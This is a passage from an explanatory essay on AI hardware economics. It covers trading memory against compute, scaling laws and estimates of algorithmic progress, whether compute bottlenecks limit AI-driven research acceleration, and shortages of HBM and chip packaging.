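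The measure of quality is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For Llama 2 7B, an older model, shrinking the cache to about an eighth of its original size raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.54. A second version of the method stores only the differences between successive layers' inputs, which are small and compress well. It cut the cache to about a tenth of its original size with a perplexity of 5.48, or to about a twelfth with 5.57.

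These savings shrink in newer models, which already share keys and values among several attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layer input has 4,096 numbers per token, while the keys and values together have only 2,048. Storing the input would double the cache, so Tomar and colleagues first compress it to the size of the keys and values. This still saves memory because the compressed input loses less quality than the keys and values do when each number is stored in fewer bits. Their method reached a perplexity of 6.32 with the cache at 21% of its original size, compared with 6.30 at 27% for a method that stores the keys and values themselves in fewer bits. Recomputation therefore makes the cache only about a fifth smaller at nearly the same quality.

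It also takes a lot of arithmetic, because the chip rebuilds the keys and values of the whole context for each new token. Tomar and colleagues calculate that an H100 could do this for up to 2,300 tokens with Llama 2 7B, or 40,600 with Llama 3.1 8B, in the time it takes to fetch the parameters. At those limits, the chip does about 350 times as much arithmetic per token as it normally would. This adds no time when the chip serves a single user, because its arithmetic units would otherwise be almost idle. But users in a batch would have to share that spare capacity, so ten users of Llama 3.1 8B would get only about 4,000 tokens each. The limits come from a model of the hardware, and Tomar and colleagues did not measure the method's speed.

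### Keeping caches on flash

An operator with spare storage can do the reverse and keep caches on flash drives, so the server doesn't process the same text again. This suits agents, which repeatedly return to a nearly unchanged context. The following estimate is for Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, with a full context of 131,072 tokens and a cache of 42.9 GB.

Rebuilding the cache from the text takes about five seconds at peak speed, including attention. Reading it from eight flash drives at 14 gigabytes per second each takes about 0.4 seconds. With chips at $30,000 each and the cost of the hardware spread over five years, five seconds of the server's time costs about 0.8 cents. Keeping the cache for an hour costs 0.05 to 0.07 cents on flash and about 1.6 cents in HBM.

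At these prices, keeping the cache on flash is cheaper than rebuilding it if the user returns within about 11 to 16 hours. For HBM, the limit is about half an hour, and less on a busy server, where the same space could serve someone else. The estimate leaves out power, flash wear from frequent writing, and competition between users for the drives. With only one drive, reading the cache would take three seconds, and most of the speed advantage would disappear.

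Keeping the cache in flash saves processing without changing the model's answers, but the server still has to load the cache back into HBM before the model can generate any output.

### Models that store more than they use

Mixture-of-experts models also use more memory to save processing. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows what the extra parameters contribute. Its models all used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP per model. The table gives their scores in percent.

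| | Dense | Mixture of experts | With look-up table | With larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

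The mixture-of-experts model had six and a half times as many parameters as the model it was compared with, but used about the same amount of computation. It did much better on every test, including mathematics and reasoning as well as trivia, so the additional parameters did more than store facts.

The last two columns add a component called Engram, which works much more like Block's list. It converts the latest two or three tokens into an address with a simple formula and fetches the numbers stored there. The model then weights those numbers according to the wider context. Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste their early layers working out familiar phrases. In an example they cite, a model uses six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales", which it could look up instead.

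To find the right balance, they kept the total number of parameters fixed and moved some of the inactive ones from the experts to the table. Prediction error was lowest with about 20 to 25% in the table. With about 60% in the table, the model did no better than an ordinary mixture of experts, and with more than that, it did worse. They conclude that here "memory cannot replace computation", because a fixed table cannot adapt to context.

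The saving in processing was modest, at 8%. The model with the smaller table reached the same prediction error as the plain mixture of experts after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the text. The larger table brought only small further gains and lowered the programming score. Cheng and colleagues think it needed more training, but their results don't show whether it did.

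Engram's main advantage may be that its table can sit outside the chip's own memory. A mixture of experts chooses its experts from intermediate results, so the server cannot determine far in advance which parameters to fetch. Engram's addresses depend only on the text, so the server can fetch the entries from ordinary DRAM while the chip works on an earlier layer. Adding a 100-billion-parameter table in DRAM slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens per second. At two bytes per parameter, the table would otherwise have filled the memory of two and a half H100s. Since a few phrases account for most look-ups, Cheng and colleagues suggest moving the rarely used entries to flash, but they did not test this.

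### Memory layers

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) went further towards pure storage. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, they replaced up to three of a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention, with a large table of learned entries. This is plausibly the right place for a table, since *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that models store memorised text in these layers, while attention identifies which text to retrieve.

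Each entry has a key, and the model chooses entries by matching a query, which is a list of numbers, to these keys. To avoid comparing the query with a million keys, the model splits it in two and compares each half with 1,024 half-keys. Pairing the half-keys gives a key for each of the 1,024 × 1,024 entries. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced this method and reported that a 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast.

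In the largest test of the table's size, Berges and colleagues added 128 billion memory parameters to a model with 1.3 billion ordinary ones. On factual questions, the enlarged model came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 18 times as many parameters but only about a tenth of the training computation.

The cost of that memory depends on how many copies of the model a company runs. At 16-bit precision, the extra parameters take up about 245 GB and need $4,000 worth of HBM in each running copy. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, training the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 58,000 chip-hours, worth $40,000 if chips cost $30,000 and last five years. The $36,000 saved on training would pay for the extra memory in about nine copies. A service running hundreds of copies would have to recover the rest of the memory cost through the lower processing per token.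 During training, the memory parameters and the optimiser's records for them would take up about 2 TB.

Storage replaces processing best for facts. With a table of about a million entries, a 373-million-parameter model scored 28.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 17.7 for the same model without the table and 24.9 for a model with nearly twice as many ordinary parameters. On two tests of common sense and elementary science, the model with the table roughly matched the bigger model. Replacing more than three layers with table lookups made performance worse, so these models still needed ordinary computation.

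### How many facts fit in a parameter

Two groups of researchers have estimated how much information an ordinary parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers. Because the researchers generated these facts at random, they knew exactly how many bits of information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

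Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only improve its predictions by memorising. They measured how many bits each model saved in describing its training data. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, but it measures raw memorisation, while theirs measures facts that a model had extracted from varied sentences.

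At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs one parameter for every two bits of facts it stores. Landauer's 10⁹ bits would fit in 500 million parameters, but models of that size fall far short of human ability. The 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in the synapse-based estimate would take 235 trillion parameters.

A model also cannot memorise most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 405B could memorise about 0.18 TB, or 0.3% of its 61 TB. Good compression might shrink the text about eightfold, but the model could still memorise only a few percent of it.

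Storing a fact in a model's parameters costs about 3,300 times as much as storing it compactly on disk. A 16-bit parameter with 2 bits of facts uses eight times as much space as the facts themselves, and HBM costs about 400 times as much per terabyte as disk. Training a model to store a fact also takes a lot of processing. Training Llama 3 405B on a 20-token fact 1,000 times takes 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about two minutes on an H100, although in practice the model also learns other things from the same training.

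A mixture-of-experts model needs less processing than a dense model of the same size and loses little storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored about 77% as much per parameter as a dense model, although it used less than 9% of its parameters for each token.

### Retrieving facts from a database

Retrieval keeps facts in a database outside the model. A search program finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud et al., 2022) describes a model with access to a database of 2 trillion tokens. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 1/25 as many parameters. Some of the gain came from copying database passages that closely matched the test text.

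At four bytes per token, 2 trillion tokens take up 8 TB, which costs about $320 on disk or $4,000 to $6,000 on flash. The search index needs more space. A developer can correct or add a fact by editing the database, without any training.

However, each use of a retrieved passage takes processing and working memory. If the search returns ten passages of 500 tokens each, Llama 3 70B needs about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read them, as much as to write 5,000 tokens. Their key-value cache also takes up 1.6 GB of HBM until the answer is finished. Retrieval therefore suits facts that a model rarely needs. For facts it uses all the time, parameters can be more efficient because the model doesn't have to read them again with every question. Retrieval can also fail in ways that parameters don't, for instance when the search misses the right passage.

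### How far these trades can move the constraint

Cheap storage reduces the need for processing most when the same result is needed again, as with an agent's cache or a familiar phrase. It helps much less with reasoning about something new, because the number of possible situations grows too fast to store an answer for each, as it did for Block's machine. Mixtures of experts are a partial exception, since their extra parameters also improve reasoning. But those parameters have to be kept in fast memory, so these models save processing by using more of a resource that is already scarce in inference.

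Using more processing to save memory can moderately relieve a memory shortage. Recomputation cuts activation memory about sixfold for a third more arithmetic, but in current models it shrinks the key-value cache by only about a fifth beyond what shorter number formats achieve. Neither reduction is close to the hundredfold gap between memory and processing in the spiking-network estimate of the brain. Moving look-up tables out of HBM helps more, because it frees space beside the processor with little loss of speed. But ordinary DRAM costs about as much per terabyte as HBM in 2026, so any savings depend on whether the rarely used entries can move to flash.

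## Does AI progress depend on more processing power?

Developers can also reduce the processing power they need by finding better ways to train models. For more than a decade they have improved their methods and increased their processing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. If progress comes mostly from processing power, a shortage of chips will slow it. Researchers could keep going with the hardware they have if progress comes mostly from better methods, unless they need more hardware to find those methods.

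### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training text or the total training compute. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as all three grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as big but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

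Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the earlier error to small test models, uncounted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

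$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it is trained on more text.

Two DeepMind models provide a test of the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Training each model took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99). Chinchilla did perform better, correctly answering 67.6% of the questions on the MMLU test of academic subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

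The formula also shows that improving a model by scaling alone takes a lot of compute. For a model with Llama 3 405B's parameter and token counts, it predicts a loss of 1.819. With ten times the compute, split equally between a bigger model and more text, the predicted loss falls to 1.781, which removes 29% of the loss above 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to the same experiments and got noticeably different constants, but theirs give a similar reduction of 34%.

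### How capability has followed compute

A small change in loss may or may not make a model more useful, so researchers also compare compute with test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. It assumes that a model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so it doesn't assume the relationship between compute and capability that researchers want to test.

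Ho and colleagues studied three families of Llama models to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe at different sizes. Ten times the compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, which matches the historical rate. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). On these central estimates, compute and software contributed about equally, but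 the uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues put the contribution of software at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total.

Since 2024, developers have also spent more compute on inference and on reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without this training, scores 2.09 on the scale Ho and colleagues use, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

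More compute seems to help here too. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Ho and colleagues place o3 0.23 units above its predecessor, o1. OpenAI may also have changed other things, and Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

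Inference compute can partly replace training compute. A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, based on two older studies, implies that training a model with ten times the compute is equivalent to running 9 to 90 times as many copies of the original. They warn that the studies covered different tasks and generations of models.

### How quickly software improves

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If that amount falls to a third in a year, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because gains from better training data also count.

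*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, is the usual starting point. It used published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to about a third each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Compute grew about ten-million-fold. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a similar rate of about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

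More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate a sixfold yearly gain, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much compute helps. Estimating compute's effect from the Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain, while using Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain, because any past progress not attributed to compute is attributed to software. Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate also covers post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

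The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It tracked the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and found that this fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found gains of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

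The last column shows what each rate would mean for a model as good as Llama 3 405B trained two years later. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train the original.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Chip-hours two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 12 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 3.4 million |
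| Ho and colleagues | capability of leading models | 6× (1–50×) | 860,000 |
| Epoch AI | all training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 310,000 |
| MIRI | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 9,000–120,000 |

Catching up is easier than leading, which explains part of the spread. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A developer trying to build the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, so MIRI's figure is better evidence of how fast followers catch up than of how fast the best models improve.

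Better data may account for much of the rest. Ho calculates that if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks carefully filtered and model-written training text explains most of the gain. He also notes that models had improved in the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on compute alone.

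### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, the LSTM, but the gain with all the improvements in place at once was only 7.9-fold. The total at small scale stayed below 100-fold even with generous allowances for data and other methods they hadn't tested.

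They found the missing gains by making the models bigger. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to compare tokens directly. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. When these results are extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

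The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and text. Both save more as compute grows. A developer working at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over the same decade.

Progress could therefore look like a steady stream of new ideas when developers were mostly getting more out of two old ones by buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, most of that measured progress would stop as well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

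$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. While $A$ is below $T$, better algorithms raise capability. Once it passes $T$, they add nothing until developers buy more compute.

The experiments were small, with models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extending the results to 2023 models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. The 2024 study looked for improvements that grow with scale and judged their effect negligible, though it used published results rather than controlled experiments.

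Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers found methods that suit large models because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, so they might achieve more without extra chips than past progress suggests.

### The software-limited scenario

Many early forecasters assumed that human-level AI would soon follow cheap hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a version of this argument by Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others. In this version, processing power exceeding the brain's will become inexpensive within a few decades, researchers will develop the software within about two decades after that, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

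Shulman and Sandberg considered the case where the software took longer. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so by the time researchers found the missing idea, there would be far more hardware than a single human-level AI needed. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that rapid progress after human-level AI is likely to be slower and more predictable if it begins early rather than late.

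Based on the price trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the processing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years. Suppose a project can just afford the processing for one human-level AI but doesn't yet have the software. If the software takes two years, the same budget could then run two copies, and if it takes 20 years, about 1,300. Alternatively, as Salamon (2011) points out, the developers could run the AI much faster than human speed. They would still need memory for each copy's work, and the price of memory has fallen much more slowly than that of processing.

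Some evidence since 2020 fits this scenario. Ten V100 chips, costing about $100,000 in 2020, could do the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. At that rate, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, a fortieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. Even at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain would use only 2.5 times as much as Llama 3's training did. If his estimates are roughly right, the brain learns from experience far more efficiently than current models, and developers lack the software to do the same.

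Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Developers could therefore have trained a much better model on the hardware of 2020 if they had had the software and data of 2025. But much of that data may have come from larger models, which they could not have trained on that hardware.

Developers' behaviour fits the scenario less well. They bought chips faster than factories could make them, and the models improved as they did. Chips would have been plentiful if developers had been waiting for an idea. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage grew as developers trained bigger models. Reasoning models come closest to an idea that arrived after the hardware, since companies already had large clusters when the method appeared in 2024. The method improved models about as much as a tenfold increase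 in pretraining compute would have, far less than the thousandfold jump that a 20-year delay could produce.

The scenario could still happen. The world's existing chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. If someone discovered how to learn as efficiently as a brain, those chips would have enough processing power for about 15 million brains, on Carlsmith's estimate. They probably wouldn't have enough memory, though, if each one needed storage comparable to the brain's synapses.

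### Do researchers need compute for experiments?

Researchers at AI companies need a lot of processing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some experiments also have to be large, because the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive in a small model.

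Whether AI progress depends on more processing power matters most if AI systems take over AI research. A company could then run thousands of AI systems as researchers, and their improvements to the software would let it run still more. If they all need chips for experiments, the process may stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, framed the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. It shows how easily a company can replace compute with researchers. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$%. With research compute $K$ and labour $L$, the total research effort is

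$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to compute. The table shows what happens if a company has 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute, assuming that both have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
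| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions, as with the company that could build only as many servers as its memory allowed. At 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the effort. Whitfill and Wu show that with any elasticity below 1, AI researchers could set off explosive growth only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers would eventually have set it off anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible.

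One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on wages, staff, computing prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute.

The other calculation measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run with models close in size to its best one. The elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers don't speed up progress without extra experiments.

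The results disagree because models grew faster than computing prices fell. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest model needs 100 times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If wages double over the same period, an operation becomes 20 times cheaper relative to labour, but an experiment becomes five times more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which looks like switching to a cheaper input if you measure the price of operations, but like paying more for something they couldn't do without if you measure the price of experiments.

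The right measure depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the elasticity. But AI researchers might keep getting better at designing small tests, which could ease the bottleneck.

The data are too limited to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but any change in it over time would. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so the estimate near zero is particularly weak.

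### Could faster research sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, took a different approach. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in compute or staff. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both had roughly tripled each year
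- the increase in research effort from a slightly more capable AI
- the increase in capability from slightly better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the measure Ho and colleagues developed.

The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

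The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated how much more productive they had become.

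The threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 9%, the same as the reported gain. But high estimates of algorithmic progress usually come with low estimates of how much compute helps, and a compute estimate below 6.5 would raise the threshold again. The effect of AI on research is also growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

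A shortage of compute for experiments could keep the gain per point low even as AI models improve. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against a self-sustaining acceleration, but some other models of the process don't address it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, excludes limits on training and experimental compute from its scope, so its results hold only if those limits don't bind.

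### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that no amount of compute will take language models to human level. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he says scaling is not enough because a machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He thinks it would have to learn this model largely by observation, as animals and children do, and notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

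He has also argued in talks that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

Reasoning models are evidence against this last argument. They write much longer answers than earlier models and are more accurate, partly because they can correct their mistakes, which the formula rules out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long the work takes a human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with these measurements, and the fitted relationship gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. So far, capability has risen in proportion to the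 logarithm of compute, with no clear sign of levelling off.

The argument about learning is harder to dismiss. A person who read for 16 hours a day for 20 years would get through about 3 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on, although people also learn by seeing and doing. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve quickly at narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly at learning in unfamiliar settings or judging which research is worth doing. They cite results from early 2026 in which models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This suggests that judgement is improving too,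 though Anthropic was testing its own product.

These results don't show whether scaling language models alone would have been enough, because developers have also added reinforcement learning and tools. LeCun could fairly say that these additions support his view that next-token prediction was not enough by itself. His critics could reply that the additions are built on the same kind of model and improve with more compute.

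LeCun's alternative, a system that learns about the world from video, would have far more raw data to process than today's language models. Unless it learned much more efficiently, it could need even more processing power.

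## Which parts of AI hardware are in short supply?

Developers buy processing power and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) together, because an AI chip comes with its memory attached. But different factories make the processors and the memory, and either can run short.

### How an AI chip is made

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints many dies on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts them apart. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking layers of DRAM; Micron uses 12 to 16. TSMC then places the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring with enough short connections to carry data between them at full speed. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

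TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If there is too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at packaging, finished logic dies have to wait. Each chip needs a fixed amount of each part, so the scarcest part limits how many chips can be made.

### What ran short in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part went to the four largest designers of AI chips: NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon. It inferred each company's chip sales from financial filings and analysts' reports, and added an allowance for NVIDIA's and AMD's inventories. It then calculated how many wafers and how much HBM those chips required from their specifications, including parts lost to defects. Finally, it divided each total by world supply 8 or 16 weeks earlier, depending on when factories used the part.

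| Part | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

To make twice as many chips, the four designers would have needed about 24% of the world's advanced logic supply, which they could have obtained by outbidding phone and PC makers. They would also have needed more than 180% of the world's supply of HBM and packaging, so they would have had to wait for factories to expand, whatever they paid.

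The HBM figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than the packaging figure. HBM has hardly any use outside AI chips, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even during a glut. Epoch also measured HBM supply by the market's size in dollars, which reflects what manufacturers sold rather than what they could have made. For packaging, Epoch used estimates of TSMC's capacity, so a share above 90% suggests that little capacity went unused.

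Buyers' behaviour is better evidence that HBM was in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the chips.

Packaging was in shorter supply than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and by the end of 2025 the four chip designers were using 80 to 85% of it. HBM supply tightened as packaging supply eased, although the designers' share of HBM rose partly because new US export controls stopped most sales to China. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion, before the controls took effect.

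Companies don't publish how many chips they sell or how many dies they lose to defects, so Epoch had to estimate both. Its estimate leaves out any inventory that Google and Amazon held, which probably makes the shares slightly too low. The estimate also covers only the chip itself, so it can't show whether networking equipment, cooling or electricity was even scarcer.

Epoch AI describes all three parts, including logic, as in tight supply since 2023. Logic limited production less than the others because chip designers could take logic capacity from other industries, but that gets harder as they use more of it. NVIDIA's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch expects AI chips to take a larger share of advanced production, which would make logic a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

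### Memory's share of the cost

In May 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what the same four companies spend on components.

| Part | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of this spending very probably rose. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share was between 48 and 56% in early 2024 and between 60 and 67% in late 2025. The ranges overlap only if Epoch misjudged the cost of every component at once, in opposite directions.

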